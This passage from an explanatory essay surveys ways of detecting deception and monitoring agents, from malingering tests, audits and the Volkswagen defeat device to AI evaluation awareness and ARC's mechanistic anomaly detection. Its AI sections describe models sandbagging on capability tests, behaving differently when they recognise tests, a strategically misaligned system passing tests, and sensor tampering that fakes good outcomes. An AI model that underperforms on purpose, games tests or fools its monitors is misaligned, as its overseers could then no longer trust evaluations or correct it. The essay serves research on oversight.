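| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may do better partly because it is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

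Some of the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because better models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting errors, at 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined checks correlate only slightly better than the exam does. The conditional check correlates clearly better on both sets of questions, but it was one of the best of ten checks and there were few forecasters.

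Consistency also stopped being a guide to accuracy when the researchers aimed for it directly. They built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had used, but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on other checks. A forecaster who derives every answer from one complete but false theory would pass all ten checks. The monitor needs either outcomes to compare with the forecasts, as in calibration, or a better-informed rival, as in cross-calibration, to expose that forecaster.

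### Pretending not to know

People sometimes gain from appearing unable to do something. A defendant may claim to have forgotten a crime, or an accident victim may exaggerate a memory problem to get more compensation. Such a person could respond to every question with "I don't remember". A *forced-choice test* prevents this by requiring an answer to every item.

Suppose an examiner shows someone 50 pictures and then 50 pairs, each with one picture from the first set and one new one. The person has to say which picture in each pair they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 18 or fewer right by guessing is

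$$P(X\le 18)=\sum_{k=0}^{18}\binom{50}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{50}\approx 3.2\%$$

Someone who remembers a few of the pictures should do better than guessing, so a person with honest memory loss has at most about a 3.2% chance of scoring this low. Such a low score suggests that the person recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. The chance falls to 0.3% for a score of 15 or lower, and to about 1 in 84,000 for 10 or lower.

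As with the nurses, 3.2% is not the probability that the person is honest. A very low score shows that the person had information about the right answers, but does not quite prove that they meant to deceive. Someone who misunderstood the instructions and picked the new picture each time would get everything wrong.

The test also misses cautious fakers. Someone who remembers every picture but deliberately gives the wrong answer 60% of the time will score 18 or lower on only about a third of such tests. With 200 items and a similar false-alarm rate, the examiner would catch them about 83% of the time. But someone who answers correctly half the time won't reliably score low, however many items the test has. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who fake an impairment deliberately randomise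 their answers in this way.

#### Scores at or above chance

An examiner can still use a runs test, which looks at the order of right and wrong answers. If the computer randomises the position of the correct picture, an honest guesser's results should look like a series of coin tosses, however the guesser chooses. A faker who knows the answers and tries to mix right with wrong may alternate too often. In 50 coin tosses, the result changes from one toss to the next 24.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 35 changes would be suspicious. Orthey and colleagues examined the runs test with 73 people they had asked to fake red–green colour blindness. The test can't distinguish an honest guesser from a faker who answers at random, for instance by ignoring the pictures.

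Another approach uses tasks that look hard but are easy even for most patients with brain injuries. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which uses 50 drawings and treats a score below 45 as a sign of faking. A score of 40 is far above chance, so the argument against someone who gets it depends instead on evidence that people with real memory disorders usually do better.

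*Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology* is an even clearer example of why that evidence matters. It uses a 24-item test of memory for numbers and puts anyone who scores below 18 in the malingering group. Someone who honestly remembered nothing and guessed would score below 18 about 99% of the time. The cut-off is therefore fair only if brain injuries almost never affect people that badly, which is the assumption behind the test.

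Failing easy items while passing hard ones is another warning sign. Half the items in the number test are easy and half are hard, and a person with a real memory problem should do worse on the hard ones. A faker has to reproduce this pattern as well as a plausible total, and may not know which items real patients find hard. But tiredness, anxiety or a slow start might also make an honest person fail easy items, so failing them is weaker evidence than a score well below chance.

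All these tests lose power when people know how they work. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* explains that someone who realises a task is easy may recognise its purpose and perform normally. It cites a finding that 48% of US lawyers think they should give their clients information about psychological tests.

### AI models that underperform

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters for AI because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, and a model that hides such an ability could be deployed with too few safeguards.

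The forced-choice method has not worked well here so far. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models instructed to underperform. According to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 test conditions produced a score significantly below chance. The follow-up instead checked whether a model favours certain answer positions, such as the third option. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking for such odd patterns before interpreting a score, as psychologists do with personality questionnaires. But models also favour certain positions when trying to answer correctly, and a more sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a normal pattern.

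A sandbagging model can score above chance. If a model that could answer 90% of questions correctly answers only 60%, it gets the same score as a weaker model doing its best. *Propensities Please* (2026) identifies this as a basic difficulty, because sandbagging is a gap between performance and ability, and the monitor may not know the model's ability. Apparent sandbagging can also turn out to be confusion. The monitor therefore has to find conditions that would reveal hidden ability and compare the results.

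In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests, and another team had to work out which. The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use *probes* to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Guessing would have got two or three right on average. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also produced false alarms.

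In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and this helped the team find the sandbagger they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. An improvement can therefore mean either that a model was hiding an ability or that it has just learned something.

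In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are sandbagging, and training improves all 10 and 40% of the other 90. Of the 46 models that improve, only 10 were sandbagging. If sandbaggers always improve, the 54 models that do not improve were not sandbagging.

For a developer, removing the underperformance may be more important than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. It lets the developer see what the model can do without having to decide whether it was sandbagging. If the training has taught an honest model something new, the test will overstate its original ability, but overstating a dangerous ability is safer than understating it.

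But the experiment was small. The final game used five models and one team of investigators, and all the sandbaggers came from one base model. Taylor and colleagues had trained them to underperform, and warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore. Training on tests where the models were not sandbagging didn't work, so the developer also needs correct answers to questions on which the model is sandbagging.

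Earlier, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed randomly disturbing a model's internal calculations. This would normally make a model perform worse, so an improvement suggests hidden ability. A similar method looked promising when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, but by then the investigators knew which models were sandbagging.

### Honest contradictions and consistent lies

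Honest people often contradict themselves and each other. Vernham and colleagues explain that liars tend to repeat the story they prepared, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event each time, forgetting some details and recalling new ones. Honest groups are therefore often no more consistent than lying ones, and are sometimes less so. Observers who tried to identify lying groups of adults by their consistency were right 52.5% to 70% of the time.

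Investigators can make it harder for liars to keep their stories consistent. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports that liars became less consistent than truth-tellers when interviewers asked about specific details and then held a second interview without warning. But looking for inconsistencies can also lead investigators to disbelieve honest people. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, people who looked for inconsistencies identified close to 70% of lies but were much worse at recognising true accounts. They recognised true accounts better when they considered only the central questions, probably because truth-tellers had forgotten minor details in the week between interviews.

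AI forecasters can be inconsistent without any sign of deceit, so a monitor who treated every contradiction as a lie could accuse them often. Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the forecasting-site questions.

Careful liars can also avoid contradictions. Vernham and colleagues describe an al-Qaeda training manual, which police in Manchester found in 2000, that tells members to practise answers to the questions they expect. Even unexpected questions may not help if most of the story is true. Suppose two burglars had lunch together last Tuesday but claim it was this Tuesday, the day of the burglary. Their separate answers about the table, the food and the waiter will match because they remember the same lunch. A dated receipt could expose the lie, but more questions about the meal would only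 make their alibi more convincing.

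## Planted tests and surprise inspections

Comparing answers fails against a careful liar partly because the monitor doesn't know the truth. In a *planted test*, the monitor creates a case whose right answer it secretly knows and mixes the case in with real ones.

### Counting the till

Rahman opens his paper with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to count the till every night and report whether the money matches the bills. Ann is too busy to check. If she pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays him for reporting a match, he will report that instead. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

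Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob knows which report will earn his pay if he counts the money, but otherwise he has to guess.

Rahman works out the payoffs when an employer occasionally tells Friday to shirk and pays Robinson for correctly reporting what Friday did. The same formula works for the till. Suppose counting costs Bob effort worth £5, and Ann takes money as a test on 1 night in 10. Bob's payment for a correct report is £5 divided by the probability of that kind of night, which comes to about £5.56 on an ordinary night and £50 on a test night.

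| What Bob does | Average pay per night | Cost of effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | £10 | £5 | £5 |
| Always reports no mismatch | £5 | £0 | £5 |
| Always reports a mismatch | £5 | £0 | £5 |

With these payments, Bob gains as much by guessing as by counting. Any increase in both payments makes counting pay more, because counting earns both and guessing earns only one. If Ann raises both by 10%, counting is worth £6 a night and guessing £5.50.

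Paying more for the rarer answer saves Ann a lot of money. If she paid the same for every correct report, Bob could be right nine times in ten by always reporting no mismatch. Counting would raise his chance of being right by only ten percentage points, so Ann would have to pay over £50 every night to make counting worth £5 of effort.

The till may also be short because a waiter stole from it. Bob can't tell who took the money, but as long as Ann causes most shortages, he does best to report any he finds. Whenever Bob reports a shortage that Ann didn't cause, she can count the till herself and pay him if he was right.

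When the employer tells Friday to shirk in order to test Robinson, the firm loses a day's work. Rahman suggests using something harmless instead, such as telling Friday to change the colour of his socks and asking Robinson to report it. The employer can also test less often, but must then offer a larger reward for a correct report on a test day. If Ann took money on only 1 night in 100, she would have to pay Bob at least £500 for noticing. She can't stop testing altogether, because Bob could then report "no mismatch" every night without looking.

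The contract fails if Friday and Robinson collude, because once Friday reveals his instructions from the employer, Robinson can collect his pay without watching. In the restaurant, a waiter who sees Ann at the till could sell that information to Bob, who would then save £5 of effort a night. Rahman finds payments that remove Friday's reason to give the secret away, but they can't prevent Robinson from buying it. With a second worker, the employer can design payments that also deter collusion.

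Ann could cheat too, by denying she took the money and keeping Bob's £50. In the basic model, Rahman avoids this by assuming that the employer's instructions can be verified afterwards. For example, Ann could write down what she took and leave the note in a sealed envelope before Bob starts counting.

Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions US officials who smuggle weapons past their own airport inspectors, shops that hire "mystery shoppers" to assess staff, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where workers who check image quality occasionally get an image whose quality is already known.

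### Audits of real cases

In a *random audit*, the monitor picks a real case by chance and examines it more closely than usual. An audit can recover missing money and uncover kinds of wrongdoing that nobody would have thought to plant, but the auditor has to work out the right answer and may fail. Planted tests are better for rare events. Searching 1,000 ordinary suitcases by hand would reveal almost nothing about whether airport staff can spot a bomb, because none of the suitcases is likely to contain one.

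Surprise inspections affect behaviour even on days when no inspector comes. A restaurant kitchen might cost £20 a day to clean properly and get 12 inspections a year. If the owner knows the dates, the kitchen will be clean on those 12 days. If an inspection is equally likely on any day, the chance of one on a given day is about 3.3%, and any fine above about £610 makes it worth cleaning every day.

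Warning people that an audit is certain can also work. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken chose some villages at random, and the study's staff told them at a planning meeting before construction started that auditors would definitely come. The government audit agency confirmed this by letter about two months later.

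Engineers later dug ten samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Olken used these estimates, along with local prices and wages, to estimate what each road cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team also built four short test roads to find out how much honest builders lose.

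In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points, although one analysis of the road data gave 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The reduction came from the quantities of material and labour. Villages had reported prices accurately even without the audit, probably because prices are easier to check.

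Missing gravel could be a sign of incompetence as well as theft. To separate the two, Olken looked at aspects of road quality that cost little, such as how compact the road was and the shape of the rocks. If the audits had reduced missing gravel by making builders more competent, these should have improved too. The audits had no effect on them, which suggests that officials were stealing less.

In the villages Olken studied, almost a fifth of the money went missing despite audits. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural failures, such as missing receipts, which are suspicious but don't prove theft. Village officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken takes this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another.

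### Test images in airport baggage

Many airports use planted images to test the screeners who check X-rays of passengers' bags. A computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener presses a button to report a threat. The screener then learns whether the threat was a test. Screeners know that the system monitors them but not which bags it will use.

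Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener's score depends partly on luck because the images vary in difficulty. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Raising that to 90%, which is advisable when a score can affect someone's job, took 357 images. By the last half-year, most scores had risen so high that they were hard to tell apart, and reaching 90% would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

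Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. A score one standard deviation higher on the test images went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the test images, so an airport should not assume that someone who catches 90% of test images would catch 90% of real bombs.

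One likely reason is that some test images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners judged 34% of a sample of test images to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images in which the computer had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those with a bag. A screener who learns to look for badly placed guns can get a high score without getting better at finding well-hidden ones.

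### Volkswagen's emissions software

A planted test measures ordinary conduct only if the agent can't tell it from a real case. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect the official emissions test, which took place in a laboratory with the car on rollers and a driver following a published sequence of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the method in a notice of violation in September 2015. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

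Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the car passed it just as a clean car would. The road results did not show that anyone had intended the excess emissions, and for about a year the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a better explanation. The European Union began requiring emissions tests on the road in 2017.

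### An agent that cannot tell

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studies what happens when an agent can't distinguish a test from the real task. In the paper's model, someone is deciding whether to deploy an AI system that may be *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with theirs. They can't punish the system, but they can test it first and erase its memory after each test. Every test looks exactly like the real task, so the system's probability of behaving well, $p$, must be the same every time.

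A misaligned system gains $R$ if it does the bad act in deployment, loses 1 if it does the good act there, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. If the developer deploys it only after good behaviour in all $N$ tests, its expected payoff is

$$p^N\big[(1-p)R-p\big]$$

A system that always misbehaves fails the tests and gets nothing. One that always behaves well passes, but then has to do the good act in deployment, which it likes even less than not being deployed. It does best by taking a chance, with

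$$p=\frac{N}{N+1}\times\frac{R}{R+1}$$

The table takes $R$ as 1.

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

With more tests, a misaligned system behaves well more often, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But its chance of passing every test still falls towards zero, while an aligned system always passes.

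If both sides have enough to gain from deployment, the developer may prefer to deploy even a misaligned system and rely on the system's uncertainty to restrain it. For instance, if $R$ is 4, the system will accept deployment as long as it has to do the good act at most 80% of the time. If a good act gains the developer as much as a bad one loses, the developer needs good acts only 50% of the time to break even. It can then run many tests and promise to deploy any system that behaves well in almost 80% of them. The promise has to be binding, because the system would have no reason to behave well if the developer were going to deploy it anyway.

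Chen and colleagues also allow the system to detect clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment. Enough tests will still catch it, provided that every clue it might detect in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The method can therefore work even if the system recognises most tests. Volkswagen's emissions tests did not meet this condition, because several clues available to the car's software, including a turning steering wheel, appeared only in deployment.

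If the monitor randomises the number of tests, even an agent that remembers earlier ones, as people do, can still be unsure whether the current task is a test. But in the model this works only if the monitor can commit to its plan, which means sometimes deploying the agent after very few tests. Without that commitment, testing is useless, because the agent knows that the last task the monitor might set must be the real one. It can behave well until then, so the monitor learns nothing from the earlier tests about what the agent will do.

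In the model, the misaligned system would rather not be deployed than do the good act. If it had the opposite preference, the developer could make it behave well every time, as long as it remained unsure whether it was being tested.

### How often AI models recognise tests

Current AI models are far from this ideal. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

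Counting only the tests a model mentions gives a lower figure, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast, a news site, reports that the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of the samples that the testing organisation Apollo Research examined, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

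Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they recognized they were being tested. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

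The effect of test awareness on models' behaviour varies a lot. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one task. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

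Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the models misjudged what the testers wanted.

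The more tests a bad model would recognise as tests, the weaker a pass is as evidence that a model is good. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, 10% of models are bad and each model takes ten tests. A bad model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a good model never misbehaves.

| Share of tests a bad model recognises | Chance that it passes all ten | Probability that a model with ten passes is bad |
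|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 54% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If a bad model recognises every test, ten passes give the developer no new evidence about whether a model is bad. If it recognises 80% of tests, ten passes give some evidence, but the developer would need about 58 tests to get as much as from ten unrecognised ones. This assumes that recognition is independent from one test to the next. If a model recognises everything a particular team writes, more tests from that team won't help.

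*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, and the organisation judged the evidence too weak to use.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes removing identifying details from past conversations and having a new model continue them. Developers can also watch what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and deployment.

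### Deception and entrapment

Planted tests deceive people, and one can object that this is disrespectful even when it does no other harm. Ann's contract requires her to hide only which nights she takes money. Bob has to know that she sometimes takes it, or the tests would give him no reason to count. Airport screeners likewise know that they will be tested but not when. Someone who takes a job knowing about the tests has accepted them in a way that the target of a secret test has not, though a person who badly needs the job may not have had much choice.

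Planted tests can also harm people who never agreed to them. If Bob reports that £50 is missing, suspicion may fall on a waiter until Ann explains. She can prevent most of this harm by explaining as soon as Bob has reported. A fake emergency planted to test a hospital's doctors would be harder to justify, since real patients might have to wait.

A different objection is entrapment, which means that the monitor caused the wrongdoing it then punishes. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a man under false names for 26 months before he ordered illegal material by post. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents approached him. English courts put more weight on what the police did. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords said that a useful guide was whether the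 police did no more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime.

Police forces have run tests on both sides of that line, or close to it. Rahman quotes an account of investigators in the United States who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Officers find lost wallets on the job, so this was an ordinary opportunity. An investigator who offered an officer in debt a year's salary to lose a file, and kept raising the offer, would create a temptation the officer might never otherwise have faced.

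An extraordinary temptation is poor evidence of how someone ordinarily behaves. If 1% of officers would keep a wallet with $50 in it and 30% would keep one with $50,000, the second test catches far more people, but most of them would have been honest about any wallet they were likely to find. A monitor who wants to predict ordinary conduct should therefore use ordinary temptations. But if giving in to a rare temptation could lead to a disaster, as with a guard at a nuclear site, the monitor may have good reason to test for it, and can move a guard who fails to another post instead of prosecuting.

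Choosing whom to test also raises a question of fairness. The same account describes tests of police tow-truck drivers already accused of stealing from cars. Testing suspects spares most innocent people from deception, but it lets investigators single out people they dislike. Random selection prevents that, but it means testing many people whom nobody suspects.

It is unclear whether deceiving an AI model wrongs it, but doing so can cause practical problems. A developer that often presents invented situations as real gives its models reason to doubt real ones, and models that wrongly believed they were in a simulation have already broken into real companies' systems. In its constitution for its Claude models, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and advises them to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model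 reliably followed that advice, its developer could tell it about every test and still learn how it behaves in real use. But the developer needs some tests that the model can't recognise to find out whether it follows the advice.

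## Evidence of how an outcome was produced

A model that recognises every test can produce the same results as an honest one, but its internal workings must differ. Volkswagen's software contained instructions that a clean car would not need, and an engineer could have found the steering wheel check by reading the code, without a road test. Investors who see a fund's positions as well as its returns have similar evidence of how those returns were produced.

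The *mechanism* behind an outcome is the process that produced it. Suppose one program checks whether a number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) by trying to divide it by smaller numbers, and another looks the number up in a stored list of the 25 primes below 100. They give the same answer for every number up to 100, so no test in that range distinguishes them. A programmer who reads the code can see the difference and predict that the program with the list will wrongly reject 101.

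By Holmstrom's principle, evidence about the mechanism is worth having if it still depends on the agent's conduct once the monitor knows the outcome. But an unusual mechanism can be acceptable. The stored list, for example, is an honest way to recognise small primes, so the monitor also needs some idea of which mechanisms are acceptable.

### Fooling the sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, has studied a case where the mechanism matters and the outcome looks perfect. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* imagines people who want an AI system to keep them safe and happy. In simplified form, the problem arises like this:

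1. The system learns from past recordings to predict what a set of cameras will show after any action.
2. In the recordings, smiling faces appear because happy people are standing in front of the cameras.
3. The system searches for an action after which it predicts smiling faces.
4. Some actions make people happy. Others feed the cameras a convincing fake, and the predicted pictures are the same.

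If faking the pictures is easier than making people happy, the search may well settle on a fake. Better cameras make that harder, but ARC worries that repeated improvements would only postpone the failure. The system would work well for a long time until it found a way round the cameras, by which time it might be powerful enough for the failure to be catastrophic.

ARC hopes that the predictor's internal calculations have to differ between the two cases. Normally, the predictor predicts a coherent picture because the picture reflects a coherent world, but after tampering it does so because someone designed the fake to look coherent. A monitor that could detect this difference could reject the plan, even if nobody had seen an example of tampering. ARC calls this approach *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

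### A number that passes for prime

The closest ARC has come to finding a case where this would fail is in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime without looking for its factors. The tester picks a smaller number $a$, called the base, and divides $a^n$ by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. For example, $2^{15}$ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

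Some numbers pass with one base and fail with another. For example, 341 (11 × 31) passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, where the remainder is 168. Trying a second base removes most of the mistakes.

It never removes 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17 and passes with every base. For any prime $p$ that does not divide $a$, the number $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. So $a^2$ leaves 1 on division by 3, $a^{10}$ leaves 1 on division by 11, and $a^{16}$ leaves 1 on division by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560:

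$$a^{560}=(a^2)^{280}=(a^{10})^{56}=(a^{16})^{35}$$

This means that $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and hence by 561. Multiplying by $a$ once more gives the remainder $a$ that the test requires. (If one of the three primes divides $a$, it divides $a^{561}$ too, so the number still passes.)

A *Carmichael number* is a composite number that passes the Fermat primality test for every base that shares no factor with it. A prime passes because it has no factors other than 1 and itself, while 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes because of three coincidences: 560 is divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1. The test result is the same in both cases, just as cameras can show the same smiling faces for different reasons.

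Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the test with every base is prime more than 99% of the time. But suppose the number must also be a multiple of 7. Only five numbers below 10,000 qualify. One is the prime 7, and the other four are the Carmichael numbers 1,729, 2,821, 6,601 and 8,911. The extra condition rules out every prime except 7, but only three of the seven Carmichael numbers. In the same way, tampering could be very rare among ordinary actions and still be common among the few actions that meet a difficult goal.

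A finer test, Rabin–Miller, does show that 561 is composite. One way to calculate $2^{560}$ is to start with $2^{35}$ and square it four times. The Fermat test uses only the final result, but Rabin–Miller also checks the intermediate results.

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| $2^{35}$ | 263 |
| $2^{70}$ | 166 |
| $2^{140}$ | 67 |
| $2^{280}$ | 1 |
| $2^{560}$ | 1 |

The step from 67 to 1 could not happen if 561 were prime. If $x^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime, the prime divides $x^2-1$, which equals $(x-1)(x+1)$. It must then divide one of the two brackets, so $x$ must leave a remainder of either 1 or one less than the prime. Here $x$ is 67, which is neither 1 nor 560. The brackets are 66 and 68, and 561 divides their product only because 66 is divisible by 3 and 11, and 68 by 17. A composite number can pass the finer test if the base is unlucky,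 but 561 passes with only 10 of its 560 possible bases.

### Can a monitor always tell mechanisms apart?

ARC's preferred plan depends on a conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, that is, without impractical amounts of calculation. Some evidence supports this. ARC knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that produce the same result but can't be efficiently told apart. Even primes and Carmichael numbers, the closest to a counterexample, turned out to be distinguishable. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a program does while remaining undetectable.

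The post nevertheless gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about every possible calculation would have consequences throughout mathematics, and most claims that sweeping are false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for mathematicians to look for one. The Fermat test itself undermines the intuition about hidden structure, since it can show that a number is composite without revealing any of its factors.

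A good test may also exist but be very hard to find. People knew the Fermat test for centuries before anyone found an efficient test that catches Carmichael numbers, in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that has only the equivalent of the Fermat test. ARC would like an automatic way to turn the weak test into a strong one, but for primes, such a method would have to reproduce the discovery made in the 1970s.

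Researchers connected with ARC later proved a negative result about a related problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) considers an attacker who alters a program so that it misbehaves on one secret input and behaves as before almost everywhere else. A defender sees the program and an input and has to decide whether the input is the secret one. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do this for all programs of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the program too thoroughly. This does not settle the question about cameras, since ordinary training is not meant to scramble anything. In 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a narrower, mathematically precise conjecture. Roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit, that property should have a short explanation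 that a computer can check.

If mechanisms can't always be told apart, the problem also affects methods other than ARC's. Training the system to answer questions honestly would not help, because the system would have no efficient way to work out whether an action involves tampering. Researchers who studied its internal calculations would have the same problem.

One objection is that people are not like prime numbers. There is little to say about a number beyond whether it has factors, but a person moves, talks and gets hungry, so a system that can predict all this surely knows whether anybody is in the room. ARC takes the objection seriously. It suggests trying to prove that such detailed understanding rules out cases like the Fermat test, and then checking that the system has that understanding. But ARC is reluctant to rely on the word "knows" without a definition, because a system that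 does enormous harm without knowing it is no less dangerous than one that knows.

Physical defences might also solve the problem. People could install so many independent sensors that faking them all would be harder than doing the job, use other AI systems to look for weaknesses, and reject any plan whose results might come from tampering. ARC worries that sensor readings end up as data on a computer, and that a system that had taken control could rewrite that data. ARC also considers it unsafe to depend on physical defences while the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

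### Written reasoning

Developers of language models have had a much easier way to learn how an outcome was produced, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *reasoning trace*, often called a chain of thought, can show that a model reached the right answer by the wrong method.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to think that a model's reasoning trace is often more than a story made up afterwards. A standard model does a limited number of calculation steps in a row before it writes each word. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on a hard enough problem some of the real reasoning has to pass through the text. They also warned that this advantage was fragile.

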